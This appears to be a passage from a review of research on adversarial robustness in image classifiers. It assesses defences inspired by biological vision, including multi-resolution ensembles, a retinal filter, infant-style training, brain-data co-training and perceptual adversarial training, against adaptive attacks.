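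Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network receives four copies of each CIFAR image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. Each copy gets its own random noise, small shift, and change of contrast and colour. The network also uses predictions from many of its layers, because the researchers found that when a perturbation fools the last layer, most earlier layers still predict the correct class.

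They combine these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. If layer $i$ gives class $c$ the score $Z_{ic}$, the rule subtracts two maxima in turn:

$$\hat Z_{ic}=Z_{ic}-\max_{c'}Z_{ic'},\qquad \tilde Z_{ic}=\hat Z_{ic}-\max_{i'}\hat Z_{i'c}.$$

The first subtraction prevents a layer with unusually large scores from dominating, and the second prevents a class from winning because of its score in a single layer. The final score for class $c$ is the third-highest value of $\tilde Z_{ic}$ across the layers, so an attack must fool more than two layers to succeed.

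An ensemble of three of these networks had a robust accuracy of 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard scored 73.7% and 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised the ensemble's scores to 78.1% and 51.3%. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, which gives them a standard error of about four points. The results table lists lower scores for individual stages of the attack, down to 68.8% and 37.3% without adversarial training, probably because an image that fooled the ensemble on one run didn't always fool it on the next.

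Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked for gradient masking by plotting the loss over a flat slice of image space that contained a known adversarial image. The loss surface was full of spikes, which make it hard to find adversarial images by following the gradient. It became much smoother when they fixed the random choices.

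They then tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an error nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real network were weak evidence of robustness.

Their own attack dealt with each obstacle separately. To get around CrossMax, they replaced it with a simple average, computed the perturbation on that version and transferred it to the full defence. To deal with the randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs:

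$$g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_k}(x),y\big),$$

where $r_k$ stands for the random choices on run $k$. With 100 independent runs, the random part of the gradient shrinks about tenfold, while the part that is the same on every run remains.

| Attack at 8/255, each step from the fourth row adding to the one above | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
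| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, further steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

This, combined with a second adapted attack, lowered robust accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. A transfer attack usually lowers accuracy less than a direct one, but here it lowered accuracy far more, which is strong evidence that CrossMax was masking the gradient.

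The evaluation used 100 images and a single network built from the released code. The larger combination behind the 71.9% figure was not public, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the version with adversarial training. Those versions might have been more robust, but their reported AutoAttack scores are no longer good evidence of that.

### A mistake in the attack, and a dispute about human perception

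The first version of this evaluation reported almost no robustness because of a programming error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each limited to 8/255, but the code applied the limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. A pixel value could therefore change by up to $8n/255$ after $n$ rounds, or 160/255 after 20. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the error, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected it. They now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program.

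Fort also ran a correctly limited attack on a stronger version of the ensemble and reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. If that figure holds, the ensemble is somewhat robust, but its robust accuracy is less than half of what the original paper claimed and well below the 42.7% for adversarial training.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people called the perturbed house a road and the perturbed sea a mountain, as the network did. Images that people see the same way as the network would not be valid adversarial images. However, Fort tested only two images and did not report what people called the clean versions, and a small picture of the sea can be hard to identify even before an attack.

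Invalid images are also unlikely to explain most of the failures. Zhang and colleagues' attack lowered the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 78 percentage points, but Bartoldson and colleagues classed only about 7% of the test images as invalid after an attack on their own robust network at the same budget. Zhang and colleagues could recognise the new class in some of their perturbations, but not in others.

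Attacks on the ensemble do produce readable pictures when the size of the perturbation isn't limited. For example, altering a blank image to raise its "cat" score produces catlike features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a network whose perturbations usually look meaningful to people will also be robust. The later evaluation contradicts this, since it found that the ensemble had low robustness despite its readable perturbations. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, with the same combination. Readable perturbations therefore don't guarantee that a network is robust, although robust networks often have them.

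### A filter modelled on the retina

Gap junctions are channels that let electric current pass directly between neighbouring cells. In the retina they even out voltage differences, which reduces noise. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid of light-sensitive cells, one for each pixel. The voltage $V_i$ of cell $i$ follows

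$$c_m\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-g_L(V_i-E_L)+\sum_j g_{\text{gap}}(V_j-V_i)+I_i .$$

Here $I_i$ is the current produced by light, $c_m$ is the cell's capacitance, and the term with $g_L$ is a leak that pulls the voltage back to its resting level $E_L$. The sum is the current from neighbouring cells, which moves the cell's voltage towards theirs. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds, and the cells' peak voltages become the input to an ordinary network.

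The researchers tested this on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, using a 30-step PGD attack with perturbations limited to 0.03, or just under 8/255. Under attack, three standard networks with the filter had accuracies of 47.5%, 68.4% and 43.6%. Training on images with random black and white pixels raised these to 83.1%, 69.1% and 85.0%. In their charts, the filter outperformed adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 45.8% on colour images with a similar perturbation limit.

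The comparison is unfair to adversarial training because Yue and colleagues computed each perturbation on the network alone, and only then passed the perturbed image through the filter. An adversarially trained network has no filter, so it faced a direct attack.

Another warning sign in their results is that two of the three networks trained with random black and white pixels were more accurate under PGD than under a single-step attack with half the budget. One scored 83.1% under PGD and 75.7% under the single-step attack. A search for the smallest harmful perturbation also took more than ten times as many steps with the filter as with other defences. The researchers see this as a sign of a deep "well" around each image, but one would also expect it if the filter were obstructing the search.

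Yue and colleagues ran the deciding test themselves by rewriting the simulation as a recurrent network with 600 time steps, so that the gradient could pass through it. Attacks using this gradient succeeded, and the perturbations resembled those for an unprotected network. They conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient. In their defence, they note that the brain sends no signals back from the cortex to the retina, but an attacker needs only a description of the filter, not such a connection.

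Other recurrent designs need the same test. Kim and colleagues (2020), for example, used sparse coding, in which only a few units represent each image. Such networks often settle on those few units gradually, as active units suppress their neighbours. An attack that ignores this process may fail for the same reason as the attack that ignored the retinal filter.

### Training on an infant's view of the world

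Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision improves over many years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images whose sharpness, colour and contrast improve as human vision does. They based the schedule on combined measurements of people from birth to age 25. In their main version, each pass through the training images represents two months of life.

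To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they split each image into spatial frequencies and deleted those with power below

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)},$$

where $t$ is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the highest power in the image, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age as a share of its adult peak. The constants β and λ set the starting threshold and how quickly it falls. Early in training, the network sees only the strongest patterns, which mostly convey an object's overall shape. All tests use normal, sharp images, so no filter stands between the attacker and the network.

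Under PGD with a budget of 0.001, the largest tested, the main version was 39% accurate, compared with 11% for a network trained on sharp images throughout. The main version's accuracy on clean images was roughly 59%, so the attack reduced it by about a third. This budget is about a quarter of one brightness step and a thirty-first of the standard 8/255, at which the main version's accuracy would probably be close to zero.

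Lu and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, at budgets up to 4/255, and these did well against white-box attacks. Infant-style training took less than a quarter of the computing time and produced networks that handled random noise better. Under the strongest black and white pixel noise, they were about twice as accurate as the adversarially trained networks. Lu and colleagues class this noise as a black-box attack, but it is random rather than computed to fool a network, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to adversarial perturbations.

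Among networks trained with only one of the three changes, those trained with the contrast change were the best protected against attacks. The sharpness and colour changes mainly helped with blur and image compression. This is a reason to doubt that the loss of detail and colour in peripheral vision contributes much to robustness by itself, although changing sharpness and colour gradually during training differs from blurring the edges of every image.

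The same networks also show that relying on shape, as people do, doesn't make a network as robust as people are. Lu and colleagues used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. When adults choose either the shape or the texture, they choose the shape about 96% of the time. The infant-style network chose the shape 83% of the time and the ordinary one 34%, but the infant-style network was still vulnerable to changes far smaller than people can see.

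### Whether the copied features explain human robustness

A copied feature could help explain human robustness if adding it made a network withstand strong attacks, and if a substitute without the biological details worked less well. None of these features has passed both tests. The network with a simulated V1 kept about 9% accuracy at the standard budget, and a wavelet filter not modeled on neurons did better. The multi-resolution ensemble kept somewhat more than 10%, and the retinal filter failed when the attack accounted for it. The infant-style training gave a real improvement, but only against tiny perturbations.

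Human experiments also give some reason to doubt that neural noise is the main protection. The brain can reduce noise by combining signals over time. If the noise is independent from moment to moment, looking at a picture for 800 milliseconds instead of 100 should reduce it by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Any protection that depended on noise should weaken, yet Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations affected people about equally at both exposures. This evidence is indirect, because those perturbations were fairly large and the brain may not combine signals over the whole exposure.

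A network defence that only masks the gradient is insecure, because an attacker can study it and adapt. People, however, face only transfer attacks, so Yue and colleagues' original test, in which the attack ignored the filter, imitates the human experiments quite well. Filtering in the retina could help explain why perturbations made for networks rarely fool people, even if it offers no protection against a perturbation designed for the whole visual system.

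But this explanation isn't specific to the retina, since almost any difference between the attacked system and the tested one weakens a perturbation. Perturbations transferred from a network that differed only in its training were almost harmless to Mądry and colleagues' robust network. People's resistance to transferred perturbations is therefore weak evidence for any particular biological mechanism.

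## Networks trained on brain recordings, human judgements or perceptual distances

Engineers who simulate a retina or primary visual cortex have to guess which biological details matter. Training a network to match measurements of biological vision avoids this guess, because the network might acquire whatever makes brains robust even if nobody has identified it. Researchers have tried this with brain recordings from mice, monkeys and people, with human judgements of similarity, and with distance measures meant to reflect the differences people notice.

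### Matching the visual cortex of mice

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed greyscale ImageNet photographs to mice and recorded from about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1). A neuron's response to the same picture varies between showings, so they fitted a small network to the recordings and used its steadier predictions instead. They calculated how similar the predicted activity patterns were for every pair among 5,000 pictures, on a scale from −1 to 1.

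They trained a ResNet-18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images and, at the same time, to find the same pairs of photographs similar that the mouse cortex did. For a pair $i,j$, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\Big[\operatorname{arctanh}\big(S_{ij}^{\text{CNN}}\big)-\operatorname{arctanh}\big(S_{ij}^{\text{neural}}\big)\Big]^2 ,$$

where $S$ is the similarity of the pair in the network or the cortex, α sets how much the match counts, and arctanh stretches the ends of the scale. Training also chose which layer to match, usually a fairly early one.

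To measure robustness, Li and colleagues took 1,000 test images and searched for the smallest perturbation of each that would make the network mislabel it. They used PGD for the L∞ norm and, for the L2 norm, an attack that follows the boundary between two labels. The table gives the median perturbation sizes.

| Training | Median L∞ perturbation | Median L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.0025 (0.64/255) | 0.09 |
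| With similarities from another network, VGG19 | 0.0028 (0.71/255) | 0.11 |
| With shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 (0.77/255) | 0.11 |
| With real mouse similarities | 0.0034 (0.87/255) | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 (7.4/255) | not given |

The mouse data increased the median L∞ perturbation needed to fool the network by about a third, but it remained below one brightness step, a change that people almost never notice. Li and colleagues quote a figure more than eight times as large for adversarial training, but point out that L∞ adversarial training protects less well against other kinds of perturbation and that their method isn't tailored to any one norm. The benefit was much clearer for random noise. At the highest noise level tested, the network trained on mouse data classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the ordinary network.

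Shuffled similarities, which no longer matched the pictures, produced more than half of the L∞ gain (0.0005 of 0.0009). Much of the improvement therefore came from having a second task of this kind, regardless of its content.

### Recordings from monkeys

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained a network to predict neural responses directly. They recorded from 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques, fitted a network to the responses, and used it to generate responses to 100,000 small greyscale photographs. A second network then learned to classify the photographs and predict these responses with the same early layers. Its loss was

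$$\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}L_{\text{class}}+\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}L_{\text{neural}}+\log\sigma_c+\log\sigma_n .$$

Training adjusts $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_n$ along with the network. Raising either one lowers the weight on its task, and the logarithms keep training from driving both weights to zero.

The study tested 14 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, but no adversarial attacks. It compared each network's accuracy with that of an ordinary one. Averaged over the corruptions, the accuracy of the network trained on monkey data was 118% of the ordinary network's, compared with 98% for a network trained on shuffled responses. Training on monkey data improved accuracy on nine of the 14 corruptions but lowered it on clean images from 49.3% to 46.3%.

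In a control experiment, Safarani and colleagues tested whether responses to clean images can teach a network to handle corrupted ones, since their neural data included only responses to clean images. They trained one network on corrupted images to make it robust to the corruptions, then recorded its responses to clean images only. A new network trained on those responses became nearly as robust in most cases, without ever seeing a corrupted image. Robustness can therefore pass between systems through responses to clean images, at least when both are artificial networks and the first is robust.

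Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, used recordings from a later stage, the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of six macaques. They adjusted a whole network so that the activity of one of its late stages had a higher centred kernel alignment with the neurons. If $X$ holds that stage's activity and $Y$ the neurons' activity, with one row per picture and the average of each column removed, this is

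$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 when the network and the neurons have the same pattern of similarities between pictures.

Networks that became more like IT also made choices more like people's and became more robust to adversarial perturbations. Dapello and colleagues checked the resemblance on animals whose recordings they had not used in training. The gains carried over to pictures of a different style but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings. This is a serious limit because a general principle of robust vision should help with any object, so the network may have learned something narrower about the objects the monkeys saw. The researchers call for larger sets of recordings.

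Guo and colleagues doubt the premise, because the IT sites they recorded from were no more robust than units in robust networks. This objection applies more to copying the responses of single neurons than to matching patterns across many neurons.

### What shuffled recordings can rule out

Adding any second task changes how a network learns, so it may make the network more robust for reasons unrelated to the brain. Shuffling the recordings tests for this by pairing each picture with the neural response to a different picture, which keeps the overall statistics of the responses but removes their connection with what the animal saw.

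The results of this test depend on the measure. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) used V1 recordings of roughly a hundred neurons each from anaesthetised monkeys. Real and shuffled recordings improved accuracy on clean images about equally, with a difference of less than 0.4%, but the network trained on real recordings withstood adversarial attacks better. Federer and colleagues (2020) found that randomly generated data with similar statistics brought gains comparable to those from V1 recordings, but they measured accuracy and tolerance of wrong training labels, not adversarial robustness.

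A difference between the results for real and shuffled recordings shows that the match between responses and pictures matters, but not that the match has to come from a brain. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaced the mouse data in Li and colleagues' method with similarities calculated from the pictures' pixels. The resulting networks were about as robust as those trained on neural data. Li and colleagues' own comparison with VGG19 had suggested that the source mattered, but VGG19 was only one unsuccessful substitute, and others could still work.

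The pixel result has limits too. The attacks were black-box, meaning they didn't use the network's gradients, and the paper acknowledges that its method is less robust than the best defences. Even so, the result removes most of the reason to credit the mouse cortex with the improvement. V1 responds mainly to edges and bars, so much of the information in its activity about how similar two pictures are may be available from their pixels.

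The choice of loss function also affects what a shuffled control shows. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) matched three stages of a small network to recordings from V1, IT and V4, which lies between them, and tested the network on 19 corruptions of CIFAR-100 images. It compared three ways of measuring the match.

| Loss used for the match | Corruptions with improved accuracy | Effect of randomising the recordings |
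|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 4 of 19 | Mild |
| InfoNCE | 2 of 19 | None |
| Deep canonical correlation analysis | 0 of 19 | Strong |

The only loss that depended strongly on the real recordings brought no improvement, and the most useful one depended on them only mildly. So a network can be sensitive to what the recordings contain without benefiting from it. Jain and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations in these comparisons.

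### Seven areas of the human visual pathway

The best evidence that biological content matters comes from human brain recordings. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used fMRI scans of a person who had viewed nearly 10,000 photographs. They chose seven areas along the pathway for object recognition, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), and trained a separate network to predict each area's activity. They then trained seven copies of ResNet-18 to classify 50 kinds of ImageNet photograph, using these predictors to guide the training.

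Each guided network had two outputs that shared all the earlier layers. One named the object and the other predicted brain activity. For $N$ photographs, the loss was

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f^t(z_i),y_i\big)+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|f^n(z_i)-g(x_i)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $z_i$ is the shared activity for photograph $x_i$, $f^t$ and $f^n$ are the two outputs, $\ell$ is the classification loss for the correct label $y_i$, and $g$ is the predictor for the chosen brain area.

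All seven guided networks were more robust than the controls under PGD attacks with an L∞ bound, and robustness rose along the pathway. Guidance from V1 and the next area, V2, helped least. V4 helped more, three later areas helped more than V4, and TO helped most. The order was the same under AutoAttack and three other attacks, and when the researchers reused the networks' features to write captions. It was also the same for CIFAR-100 images, though the gains were smaller, and was similar with recordings from three other people.

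Shao and colleagues compared the guided networks with four controls. One had no guidance, another learned to match an untrained predictor, and two learned to match V1 or TO activity for the wrong photographs. All four were about equally vulnerable, so neither the second output nor the statistics of brain activity explains the gains. Shao and colleagues also trained five networks with stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages large parameters and makes a network's output change more smoothly. At similar smoothness, the guided networks withstood transfer attacks better than these five and relied more on shape.

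The order of the areas is harder to interpret because the quality of the recordings varied. TO had the clearest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor, and Shao and colleagues accept that this may be why it helped most. TO is also better known for its response to motion than for object recognition. Adding noise to the TO recordings until they were no clearer than those from V1 would help to show whether TO's advantage came from the quality of its recordings or from the area itself.

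The study also does not compare guided networks with robust ones. It reports accuracy under attack as a share of each network's own clean accuracy, which works for ranking the guided networks but makes them hard to compare with the entries on RobustBench. Recordings of electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) seem to produce smaller robustness gains, judging by the title of *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024).

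### Testing whether spatial frequency explains the gains

People recognise objects using a narrow band of spatial frequencies, about 28 to 56 cycles per image, and Subramanian and colleagues had suggested that a network with a similar band might be more robust. Other researchers had proposed that brain data improve robustness by making networks rely more on coarse detail. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* tests both ideas on the guided networks.

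The researchers first computed PGD perturbations at 4/255 and measured how each one's energy was spread over spatial frequencies. A perturbation of limited size should concentrate its energy at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. Across the guided and control networks, perturbations for more robust networks tended to have more energy in the human band (a rank correlation of 0.98) and below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87), and less in the finest band, from 56 to 112 cycles per image (−0.81).

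These correlations are not decisive, because anything that changes steadily from V1-guided to TO-guided networks will correlate with robustness. The researchers therefore trained new networks to favour particular frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of light and dark at some frequencies while keeping the strength of each frequency the same, which left recognisable structure only in the remaining band.

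| Structure in the altered training images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Kept only in the human band | Lower, and lower still with more altered images |
| Kept only in coarse bands | Similar or slightly higher |
| Kept in the human band in some images and below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
| Removed only from the human band | Lower |
| Removed only below 3.5 cycles | Lower by a larger amount |

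The training shifted the networks' sensitivity as intended, so an ineffective manipulation doesn't explain the human band's failure. Training on coarse structure shifted sensitivity much further than brain guidance had, yet improved robustness less. The networks' internal patterns of similarity also stayed much less brain-like than those of the guided networks. Greater use of these frequencies is therefore more likely a by-product of brain guidance than the reason it works.

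This counts against the simplest version of Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion, although training on scrambled images is a crude way to give a network a human-like frequency band. Neurons within one brain area prefer different frequencies, whereas this training shifted the whole network's preference in one direction. In earlier work, a fixed blurring layer improved robustness, but it also changes the gradient that an attacker uses, which raises the problem of gradient masking.

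The researchers favour the explanation that guided networks group pictures of the same category more tightly and make the groups easier to separate, so a small change is less likely to move a picture across a boundary. According to the paper, earlier work reproduced the pattern of gains by giving networks only the coarse arrangement of categories found in human brains. If a coarse arrangement is enough, it may also be available from sources other than brain scans.

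### Human judgements of similarity

Judgements are much cheaper to collect than recordings. In a common task, people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ inside a network, the network's predicted probability that people will choose $k$ is

$$p(k)=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}},$$

and training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices more probable.

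The main results concern other kinds of robustness. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths (2023) compared existing networks and found that those whose measures of similarity between images were closer to people's coped better with changes of image style and with "natural adversarial" images. These are unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify, so they don't test robustness to small computed perturbations. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate human judgements and transferred the structure of its representations to large vision models, which then did better on images unlike their training data.

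There is little reason to expect training on human judgements to protect against PGD. A person who says that a hammer is the odd one out beside two dogs is comparing images that are very far apart. That judgement doesn't directly limit how a network responds when every pixel of one dog image changes by 4/255. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares how human-like existing networks are with how well they resist attacks. A correlation between the two could arise because adversarial training makes networks more human-like, so it wouldn't show that training on human judgements makes them robust.

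### Adversarial training within a perceptual distance

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* keeps adversarial training and replaces the L∞ bound with a version of LPIPS, the network-based image distance. During training, the attack may use any perturbed image $\tilde x$ whose perceptual distance $d(x,\tilde x)$ from the original is at most ε. Pulling an image back inside an L∞ bound only requires trimming each pixel value, but there is no such shortcut for $d$. The attack can instead subtract a penalty when the image strays too far, and maximise

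$$L(\theta,\tilde x,y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big),$$

with a larger λ making the limit stricter.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues developed the method and tested it on CIFAR-10 and 100 classes of ImageNet. They used five kinds of attack that were not part of the networks' training: L2 and L∞ perturbations, small spatial distortions, recolouring, and changes made through JPEG compression. They counted an image as correct only if a network classified it correctly under all five attacks. By this measure, their networks were more than twice as accurate as the next best.

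Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that their distance closely approximates the limits of human perception. Later evidence makes that doubtful. Perturbations can fool LPIPS, and in Fazlija and colleagues' study, other measures predicted people's ratings better. The wider protection doesn't depend on this claim, because a distance can cover many kinds of change without matching what people see. Croce and colleagues' robust versions of CLIP are harder to fool and could provide a better distance for the same training.

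This method has the strongest results against attacks of any in this section, and it uses the least human data. Its version of LPIPS leaves out the weights fitted to people's judgements, so the training signal comes entirely from a network's internal activity. The protection comes from searching for harmful perturbations during training, which none of the methods based on recordings or similarity judgements do.
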